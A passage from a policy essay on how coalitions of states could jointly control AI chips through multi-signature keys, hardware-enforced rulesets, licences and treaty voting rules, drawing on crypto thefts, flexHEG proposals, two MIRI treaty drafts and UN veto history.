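Bybit required approval from at least three signers (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). The thieves altered what the signers saw, so they did not need to steal the signers' keys. Staff approved what looked like a routine transfer to the correct destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. An expert quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says the staff signed without checking the full details on their own hardware devices.

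As with a corrupted log, additional signers would have helped little if they had trusted the same display. In an enforcement system, each approver should read the order on a device that her own institution supplies, and the device should display the site, action and duration directly from the message she is about to sign. Enforcement orders are short enough to make this practical, but the safeguard works only if each approver reads the order before signing.

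The Ronin theft of March 2022 was possible because one company had access to enough keys to approve a withdrawal. Ronin, a network built for an online game, required approval from five of its nine validators. The game's developer ran four of them and could still sign for a fifth through access left over from a temporary arrangement. By breaching that company, the thieves obtained five valid approvals and took more than $600 million.

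Such delegations would tempt coalition members too. A small state might let an ally's technicians look after its key, or two states might rent servers from the same cloud company. The coalition should audit who can actually use each key, and cancel temporary permissions on a fixed date.

In November 2017, a user disabled, apparently by accident, a piece of software that hundreds of Parity multi-signature wallets relied on. Nothing was stolen and the owners still had their keys, but they could not move funds worth about $150 million, even with every holder's consent. If all governed chips relied on one program to check signatures, a fault in it could leave a coalition unable to stop a data centre that had broken the rules or restart one that had not. A second way to issue orders would help if it required as many approvals as the first. With fewer, it would become the easiest way to abuse the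 system.

### Coerced signatures

None of these cases involved a holder who signed under threat, but a coalition of states has to expect it. A government can make an official sign by threatening her with prison, and the chip will accept her signature like any other. A split key can prove how many holders signed, but not whether they were independent, informed or free from coercion.

The mathematics of splitting a key cannot prevent one state from pressuring several holders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state that can pressure three holders can both order a suspension and block one. The coalition should therefore choose holders so that no state can pressure more than two of the five, whether through the places where they live, the institutions that employ them or the companies that run their equipment.

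## Chips that obey only jointly signed rules

In the hypothetical case, analysts and officials had to notice a forbidden training run and stop it. A chip could instead block the run automatically if it carried rules about which computations it may perform. The approvers would sign those rules in advance, so nobody would have to vote during a run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for this, called flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small computer placed between the chip and the outside world. This is the security processor that rival blocs could duplicate. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys inside and may also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The mechanism is separate from the guarantee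 processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The *ruleset* is the set of signed instructions that determines which computations the guarantee processor allows. To replace it, the approvers sign a new version. As with separately signed orders, the guarantee processor accepts the new version once it has k valid signatures from different approvers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out this check in a few lines of code.

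A new version can also change k or the list of approvers. If three of five approvers could make any change, those three could remove the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for new software and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Changes to the approval procedure should require the highest threshold.

### How chips could enforce a compute ceiling

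Suppose the ruleset forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The work is spread over many chips, so the guarantee processors have to add it up. Each processor keeps a log of how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges that log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip, and blocks further work if the total exceeds the limit.

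Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000. If the first chip kept only a running total, it would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

A company might save a half-trained model and later feed it back in as if it were ordinary outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose holding back large amounts of unexplained data, perhaps for three months. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a company would need ten stages to reach 10²⁷, and the three-month waits between them would add up to more than two years.

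Many other rules are harder to automate. If someone uses an AI model to search for flaws in software, no one can tell from the computation whether they intend to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect rulesets would need support from inspections and intelligence work.

### Unanimity, expiry and extension

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic configuration in which major states or groups of states must all sign any change to the rules. Each ruleset expires after a set time, three months in their example. A smaller group of these approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset without altering it.

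Unanimity prevents a majority from writing rules against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. But it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the limit. Suppose the chips start with no compute ceiling, and the strictest ceilings that five approvers would sign are 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictest ceiling all five would sign is then 10²⁶. Under a 4-of-5 rule the ceiling could be 10²⁵, and under a 3-of-5 rule 10²⁴. Adding a sixth approver could raise the unanimous ceiling but never lower it.

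This result depends on the chips' initial rules. If the chips leave the factory with a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, raising it also requires every approver's signature, so the most cautious approver decides how far it can rise.

Expiry deals with owners who don't install a new ruleset. A clock in the device counts down, and the chip locks if no new version arrives in time. If the coalition instead asked owners to report which version they run and threatened to retaliate against those who fall behind, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter ruleset, and in the meantime only its own chips could break the new rules.

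With a three-month lifetime, an owner who renewed the old ruleset just before the approvers closed a loophole could still complete about a dozen training runs like the one-week run in the invented case. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first rulesets might last only a month, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly.

If a ruleset cannot be extended past its expiry date and all approvers must sign the next one, any approver can refuse to sign until it gets a concession, a tactic called *hold-up*. Letting the current ruleset lapse would lock every governed chip in the world. A week before the deadline, a state that had fallen behind in AI might demand a copy of a rival's best model in exchange for its signature.

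Letting a smaller group extend the current ruleset weakens that threat, but it creates a way to cheat. If any one approver can grant an extension, one of the five states could agree with the others on a stricter ruleset and secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder for approvers to secretly keep the old rules, but brings back the hostage problem, in which approvers refuse to extend unless the others meet their demands. If an extension needs m of n approvers, any m can commit the first abuse and any n − m + 1 can commit the second. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With five approvers and m = 3, either abuse takes three states. With three approvers and m = 2, any two can do either to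 the third.

Aarne and Petrie offer two further remedies. The first is for chips to prove remotely which version they run, although a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and then use them in a secret data centre. The second is to lock each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and never signs two conflicting versions. This would also require proof that no copy of the key exists elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

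### Voting on rule changes

A change could require k of n votes instead of unanimity. Aarne and Petrie imagine that states might hold different numbers of votes, and that a large multinational company might bargain for one. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change by itself, not n − k as they write. For example, if a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it.

Every major state would probably insist on enough votes for a veto. Five states can each have a veto only if a change needs at least 81 out of 100 votes, which is close to requiring unanimity. A state might accept fewer votes if it could not predict whether it would usually be in the majority or the minority.

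### Limits on what the approvers can do

Approvers have less power over chip owners if some computations are always allowed. A *baseline ruleset* is a simpler and stricter set of rules that takes effect when the current ruleset or licence expires. It might permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, as well as specific jobs the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a model they consider safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights.

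In the invented case, a baseline ruleset would let the company keep serving customers with approved models while officials investigated, so a wrongful suspension would harm it much less. The chips would still block a large training run.

The baseline also weakens hold-up, because a lapsed ruleset no longer stops all work, and it makes majority voting easier for an outvoted state to accept. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would agree to go without frontier AI research indefinitely. The baseline must also be right from the start, because the approvers could not force owners to install a correction. A loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted, and a permanently approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later.

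Ansari describes a cruder fallback, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 1,600 chips in the invented case would then need about 100 weeks instead of one to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody would have to judge which jobs are safe, but the slowdown would also cripple an innocent company's business.

*Rules about future rules* would restrict what the approvers can approve. The original version of flexHEG, developed by David "davidad" Dalrymple, included such restrictions so that nobody could later require chips to report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to write a precise definition of a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" and build it into a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change. A lower limit on the compute ceiling would be easier to define, since it is a number, but it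 would need the same unchangeable layer, or a later update could replace the software that checks it.

A *ratchet* allows the rules to loosen but never to tighten. Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates work almost the same way, because owners will install a new version only if it gives them more options. The ratchet protects owners from abusive new restrictions, but it also prevents the coalition from tightening the rules when it discovers a new danger and from forcing owners to install security fixes.

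A ratchet makes the most sense if the first ruleset is very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, states might ban every computation above a moderate size, then allow particular kinds as evidence accumulated that they were safe. Even then, better training methods could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous, and the approvers could not lower the limit.

### How operating licences reverse the approval rule

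A ruleset normally treats all chips alike, whereas an operating licence applies to particular chips and so suits action against a single suspect. Petrie and colleagues describe two ways for several governments to share control of licences. In one, a chip needs a licence from any one of the governments. In the other, it needs licences from all or a majority of them, which Petrie and colleagues say would "ensure international accountability".

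A government disables a chip by withholding its licence, so the number of licences a chip needs determines how many states it takes to shut it down. If any one of five states can license a chip, all five must refuse before it stops. Requiring all five licences sounds the most demanding, but it lets any one state shut down a rival's chips by refusing.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that, as in the earlier example of five officials, each state independently refuses a licence to a guilty company with probability 0.9 and to an innocent one with probability 0.1.

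| Licences the chip needs | Refusals that disable it | Chance that a guilty company's chips stop | Chance that an innocent company's chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.590 | 0.00001 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.991 | 0.0086 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.410 |

If a state fails to send a licence on time, the effect is the same as if it had refused. If each of five states independently misses 1% of its weekly deadlines, a chip that needs licences from all five will miss a renewal in 4.9% of weeks, or two or three times a year. A chip that needs licences from any three of the five will almost never stop for this reason.

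Withholding licences would be especially useful in a situation that Aarne and Petrie mention, where a government hides chips in a secret data centre and claims to have lost them. The other states would have less reason to worry if they could be sure that nobody was licensing the missing chips. But if any one state's licence is enough, the government that hid the chips could license them itself. Petrie and colleagues note that proving a licence was never issued is harder than proving that it was, so the others might not find out.

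Some states may want the power to disable a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss giving each bloc a veto over much of the others' AI computing. They expect blocs to use it rarely, but the threat would let a state that was behind in AI bargain for the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They compare it to "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Such a veto deliberately creates the power to hold up others, which could prevent one state from dominating, but states could also use it to extract concessions unrelated to AI.

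### A state that evades the rules and vetoes the repair

In Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case, a state secretly finds a flaw that lets it free a very large number of its own chips from the ruleset. The other approvers discover this and draft a new ruleset, but the state refuses to sign it. The freed chips can run anything, while the other states' chips still enforce the old limits. If the ruleset then expires and nobody can extend it, those chips stop working.

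They write that the mere possibility of this could make binding rulesets unacceptable to many key states. States that fell behind might also take drastic action to stop one government from gaining so much power.

An extension by majority vote would keep the other states' chips running, but only under the old limits. A 4-of-5 rule would help more, because four states could loosen the rules without the fifth. A repair alone would achieve little, since a state that had already freed its chips would have no reason to install it. The veto is harmful mainly because it prevents the other states from freeing their own chips. However, a 4-of-5 rule would also let four states write rules against a fifth that has done nothing wrong.

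### Whether verification alone would be more stable

States could use the same hardware without any binding ruleset. The chips would produce signed evidence of what they had computed, and a state that broke the agreement, or refused to provide evidence, would face retaliation. This arrangement would give no approver a new power to stop a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie think it may also be more stable, and support this with a simple model of two rival states.

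In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth U × (1 − d) × w, and the state does better to keep it if that is less than 1:

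w < 1 / (U × (1 − d))

Aarne and Petrie's main example uses U = 1.5 and d = 10%, which gives a limit of 74.1%. They round this to 75% in their summary, but at 75%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly more than keeping it.

The paper's second error is more important. It says that if d is greater than 1/U, a state gains nothing by defecting, however large its head start, but the paper's own payoffs give the condition d > 1 − 1/U. If winning is worth 4, the paper's formula implies that a catastrophe risk just above 25% is enough to remove any gain from defecting, when the risk actually has to exceed 75%.

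The payoffs give these limits on the first defector's chance of winning:

| Value of winning (U) | Catastrophe risk 10% | Catastrophe risk 30% | Catastrophe risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

The result is very sensitive to how much states value winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They chose U = 1.5 as a compromise. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount they held, U would be somewhere between 2 and 10. With U = 3 and a 10% risk, the limit is 37%, which is lower than the 50% chance a state would have with no head start, so even instant detection would not make the agreement stable.

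The assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe also favours stability. States would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed, and the paper acknowledges that this makes defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%.

Even within the limit, a state can break an agreement out of fear. With U = 1.5, d = 10% and w = 65%, breaking the agreement first is worth 0.88, compared with 1 if both states keep it, so a state that trusts its rival will keep it. But a state whose rival breaks it first gets only 0.47. If a state thinks its rival is more than 23% likely to break the agreement, it does better to break it first.

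The case for verification depends on w. When one state breaks a verification agreement, w stays near 50% because the other state's chips are unrestricted and it can respond immediately. Under a binding ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to evade the rules gains a longer lead, because its rival must first work out how to free its own chips. If w were 55% under verification and 80% under a ruleset, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.74 and 1.08 respectively, using the paper's other figures.

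But this comparison leaves out how hard it is to defect. Under a verification agreement, any state can start a forbidden training run at any time, whereas under a ruleset it must first defeat the hardware or gradually build up a stock of chips without guarantee processors. Binding rules therefore make defection more rewarding but less likely to be possible. States could reasonably prefer a ruleset if they trust the hardware, or verification if they suspect a hidden flaw.

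Aarne and Petrie describe one situation that favours a binding ruleset, in which a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours and retaliation would come too late. In April 2025, they did not find this particularly plausible. They also warn that if a verification agreement collapsed, every state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race.

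### Joint approval of individual training runs

States could approve each large training run instead of approving general rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might run certain kinds of training only if one or more authorities had signed that specific run. This is more precise than an operating licence, because authorities could refuse one run without stopping the rest of a data centre's work.

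Ansari reviewed such proposals in April 2026 and compared them to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He found no prototype and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of his four grades. The open problems he listed include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay their approval adds, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

It is difficult to decide how the chips should treat a signatory that does not respond, because either option can be abused. If a run cannot start without every signature, a state can block a competitor by ignoring its request, without having to defend a refusal. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, a company can time its request for a holiday, or an attacker can cut a signatory's communications. A rule requiring three of five signatures would still work if two signatories were silent, but not if a network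 failure affected most of them.

The signatories also need to agree on what they are signing. If they sign only the name of a project, the company could change the training data or use ten times as many chips. If they sign a detailed description, they learn more of the company's secrets, and every correction to the code may need new signatures. One compromise would be to sign a hash of the main program and a compute ceiling that the guarantee processors enforce. The company could then restart after a hardware failure without new signatures, as long as its total compute stayed below the ceiling.

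### How ready the technology is

The parts of the proposal differ in maturity. Ansari's grades, from best to worst, are currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed licences using security features of existing chips | Near-term |
| Signed licences that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable records from flexHEG chips | Requires R&D |
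| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Multi-signature approval of training runs | Speculative |

The political grade for remote disablement reflects concerns about sovereignty. Ansari notes that proposals to divide this power among several jurisdictions are only concepts, without detailed designs.

Barnett and colleagues also gave monitoring or restriction through chip hardware their lowest grade in 2025. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more optimistic in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They want a global "pause button" for AI training and argue that credible mechanisms for it already exist, but they concede that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, which could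 help identify what a chip is doing.

Counting signatures is easier than building the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear whether they could withstand an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt such enclosures to the size and heat of AI chips.

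Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2028 and early 2033.

A firmware update to existing chips would be faster, and might be enough to make them require regular authorisation. But secure boot relies on the manufacturer's signature, so the manufacturer, or a government able to compel it, could sign another update that removed the joint approval rule.

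## Requiring several states to agree before enforcement

A chip can count signatures, but governments have to decide which states may sign and how many must agree. The earlier voting examples mostly involved disagreement caused by error. States also disagree because they want different things, and better evidence doesn't resolve those disagreements.

### How veto players protect the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of what happens when several parties, which he calls veto players, must consent to a change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) compares political systems by the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Change is easy when this set is large and impossible when it is empty.

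One policy dimension is enough to show the mechanism, though his diagrams use two. Two treaty drafts from MIRI allow at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites) per year in any one state. Suppose a council is considering a new limit, and each member prefers whichever number is closer to its ideal. State A's ideal is 60. It prefers any limit from 21 to 99 to the current 20, because 20 and 100 are equally far from 60. State B's ideal is 40, so it prefers anything from 21 to 59. State C's ideal is 30, so it prefers anything from 21 to 39.

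| States that must all agree | New limits they all prefer to 20 |
|---|---|
| A | 21 to 99 |
| A and B | 21 to 59 |
| A and C | 21 to 39 |
| A, B and C | 21 to 39 |
| A, B, C and D, which would like 10 | None |

Replacing B with C shrinks the set of changes that both states accept, because C's ideal is further from A's. Adding B to A and C changes nothing, since B accepts every change that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". State D prefers only limits below 20, so its veto rules out every change the others want. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide on its own to how easily a rule can be revised, since ten like-minded states could revise one more easily than two rivals.

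If three votes out of four were enough, A, B and C could outvote D and choose any limit from 21 to 39. Tsebelis gives a historical example of such a switch. Governments in the European Community decided by unanimity in practice until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. They then introduced hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new voting rule may not fully explain this, since governments that gave up their vetoes presumably already wanted a single market.

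For Tsebelis, whether stability is good depends on whether one likes the status quo. In an enforcement system, a veto can block an inspection, which protects the suspect, or block an increase in the compute ceiling, which protects the existing limit. A council of rivals may therefore be as slow to enforce a ban as to relax it.

### Repeated bargaining and the right to leave

In this model, each player compares a single change with the status quo. But states on a council deal with one another repeatedly, and a state may accept a change it dislikes because it expects the others to return the favour.

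Suppose two states consider one change each year. Each change brings 4 units of benefit to one state and costs the other 1, and chance decides which state benefits. If each state vetoes whatever hurts it, no change ever passes. If both always consent, each gains an average of (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 units a year. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, and suppose that a single veto ends the cooperation for good. Accepting a loss of 1 this year is then worthwhile if

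1.5 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

A state that values next year half as much as this year would therefore consent, and the council could keep adapting its rules even though both members have a veto.

This works only if the states take turns benefiting. If the changes favour one state only one year in four, its average gain falls to 0.25 units a year, and it needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep cooperating. At one year in five, it gains nothing by cooperating. A state that expects to be the one usually suspected has little reason to trade favours over inspections. The same is true of a state that believes one secret training run could give it a permanent lead, because it would no longer need the others' goodwill.

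States can also protect themselves by leaving. The founding treaties of international organisations tend to use vetoes and exit clauses as substitutes, because a state that can block decisions has less need to be able to leave easily. The UN Charter gives five states a veto and has no withdrawal clause. The International Monetary Fund takes most decisions by weighted majority, and any member can leave by giving written notice. An AI agreement can't let states leave so freely, because a departing state would keep its AI chips.

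### Two drafts with opposite voting rules

The two MIRI drafts take opposite approaches to vetoes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member Executive Council in which each member has one vote and none has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) have permanent seats, and the other ten go to states elected from different regions for two-year terms.

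The other is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, in which the council's first two members, the United States and China, each hold a veto over the council and the technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement stays flexible if few states have to consent to changes. The council can admit more members later. It can also let other states join debates and see sensitive information without giving them a vote or a veto.

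| Decision | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site | 8 of 15 members | Both members |
| Finding that a state broke the agreement | A majority | Both members |
| Appointing the head of the technical body | Two-thirds | Both members |
| Approving a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The technical body | Inspectors from both the United States and China |
| Exempting an activity from the training limits | The technical body, with two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |

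The book draft is ambiguous about what counts as a majority for a finding of breach. Ten members make a quorum, so if a majority of those present is enough, six states could rule that a superpower had broken the treaty.

The only veto in the book draft lets any state that joins block amendments to the treaty, including changes to its voting procedures. A permanent member of the Security Council that regretted giving up its veto could therefore not get it back if any other party objected.

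An outvoted power would also find it hard to leave the treaty. A departing state must give a year's notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chip-making equipment. Even after it leaves, other states may use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These conditions make sense for a treaty that would fail if a single state defected, but an outvoted power would have no veto and no attractive way to leave. A major state may find that harder to accept than any particular limit on training.

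### The same suspected breach under both drafts

Suppose satellite images and a whistleblower's documents point to an undeclared data centre with 1,600 AI chips, and another state asks for a challenge inspection.

Under the book draft, a request to inspect a site in a country without a seat on the council needs eight votes. A powerful ally of the suspect has only one vote, so it would have to persuade seven other members to refuse. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that ally can block the inspection alone if it is the United States or China.

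The contrast is sharper if the site belongs to a council member, because nothing in either draft's articles on the council, inspections and disputes bars a suspect from voting. Under the book draft, the suspect can cast one of 15 votes against the inspection, but in a council of two, it must consent to its own inspection.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each impartial member approves a justified inspection with probability 0.9. Under the book draft, a guilty council member with five loyal allies on the council would have a 77% chance of being inspected, and would need seven allies to be certain of blocking the inspection. Under the two-member council, the chance of inspection is 81% if the suspect is an outsider that neither member protects, and zero if the suspect is the United States or China.

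Barring a suspected state from voting would help a council of 15, but in a council of two it would let the accuser decide alone. For the rule to work there, the council would need outside members or a neutral body that could order inspections.

Under majority voting, by contrast, eight hostile states could repeatedly order inspections of a rival's most sensitive sites, up to the limit of 20 a year. Both drafts offer some protection, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must each approve the team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors for this purpose. But if the inspected state can reject inspectors after the council has voted, it regains the veto that the voting rule took away, so the parties would need to settle the lists in advance.

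### Force without a vote

Neither draft requires the council's consent for the most drastic response. A state with credible evidence of a serious breach may take "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions. The state itself decides whether its action meets these conditions. In the book draft, the council reviews each action, and misuse can be penalised.

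Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs two approvals, while a military strike needs one. If China refused an inspection, the United States could bomb the site with weaker evidence than the inspectors would have gathered. A strike is also far harder to reverse than an inspection, so it should need more approvals.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. They hope quick rulings will persuade states to wait. The threat of force could also discourage vetoes, because a suspect with nothing to hide would rather admit inspectors than risk an attack. But the threat may not be believable against a nuclear-armed suspect, and a treaty that authorises force in advance could make a panicked strike easier to justify.

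### The chemical weapons investigation in Syria

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto against a monitor that accuses its ally, as happened with a team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. In August 2015, the Council created this joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the global ban on chemical weapons, to identify who had used them. Until then, OPCW investigators could establish only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons.

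The joint team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks. The team's mandate was due to expire in November 2017, and on 24 October Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension. Two days later the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. It vetoed two further attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November, and the team shut down.

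In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Russia voted against but could not block the decision, because the OPCW needs only a two-thirds majority and no member has a veto. A new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. In April 2020, it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and it later blamed the air force for an attack on the town of Douma.

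The replacement team kept the most important function, naming those responsible. But it started about 19 months after the first team ended, and the Douma attack killed 43 people in between. Syria also refused to let the new team into the country.

The new team did not report directly to the Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member. This mattered less than it might seem, because in February 2017, while the joint team still existed, Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks. OPCW members imposed their own penalty in 2021 by suspending Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

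### The North Korea sanctions panel

From 2009, a panel of experts helped the Security Council monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel investigated smuggling, banned weapons sales and cybertheft, and published its findings. Its eight experts included one from Russia and one from China.

The UN Security Council had to renew the mandate of its North Korea sanctions panel every year. On 28 March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The United States and its allies were by then accusing Russia of breaching the sanctions by buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and the panel was investigating those alleged purchases. The panel closed at the end of April.

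Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement in October 2024. Their Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team works outside the UN, so Russia has no veto over it. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

The new team still publishes evidence, and no longer needs Russian and Chinese experts to agree on the wording. But it lacks the UN's authority and the participation of Russia and China, which both border North Korea. Its eleven members are the United States and ten of its partners, so a government that distrusts the United States can more easily dismiss the findings.

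The sanctions themselves survived. They have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. The same voting rule thus ended the panel and preserved the rules it monitored, as veto player theory predicts. Both the Syrian team and the North Korean panel were vulnerable because their mandates expired unless the Council renewed them. The founders of an AI monitor could give it a permanent mandate instead, so that closing it would require the consent that renewal required in these cases. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied similar reasoning to sanctions, which could return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.)

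A replacement AI monitor might lose more evidence than these two substitutes did. Investigators can study chemical attacks through witnesses, soil samples and videos, and can follow smuggling through ship movements and bank records. Satellites and electricity use might show that a data centre exists, but a monitor needs logs or equipment inside the building to learn what the chips are computing. A veto that removed the inspectors would also remove most of that evidence.

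### Why Moscow refused punishment without a veto

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the system was working.

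Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. Moscow also refused to give up its veto. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the seats in the UN, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. The plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the United States still had its own bombs. Even if the United States had later destroyed them, it would still have known how to build more. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

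The history therefore doesn't prove that the voting rule caused the plan to fail. Some Americans thought the rule unnecessary. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version, argued that punishing a great power would mean war, and that no voting procedure could determine whether other countries would fight.

His argument suggests a compromise between the two MIRI drafts. A council could order inspections and publish findings by majority vote, while major powers kept a veto over penalties. A veto could then stop the council from punishing a guilty state, but the findings would still be public, and other states could decide for themselves how to respond. A major power might still reject this arrangement, since published findings alone can justify sanctions or an attack.

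### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

The United States led in atomic technology in 1946 and offered to place it under international control, but it rejected that idea for AI in 2026, when it was again the leader. President Donald Trump told the UN in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, Trump said he preferred not to "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was far ahead.

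China's public position was different. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for an early global governance framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN. He also criticised American efforts to build technology supply chains that depend less on China. If "consensus" gives every participating state a veto, China could support such a framework without risking an inspection it did not want.

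The Irish Times reported that more than 20 leaders endorsed a call by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, for mandatory independent testing of new AI models before deployment and international reporting of safety incidents. Støre and Stubb also urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. That would be a start on verification, but convening states is a much weaker power than ordering an inspection. China did not sign the call. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, separately suggested considering a UN framework convention on AI safeguards.

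The United States and China made some progress between themselves at the September summit, where Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

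Such a channel gives neither government a veto, because each can send a warning without the other's consent. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and that one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country.

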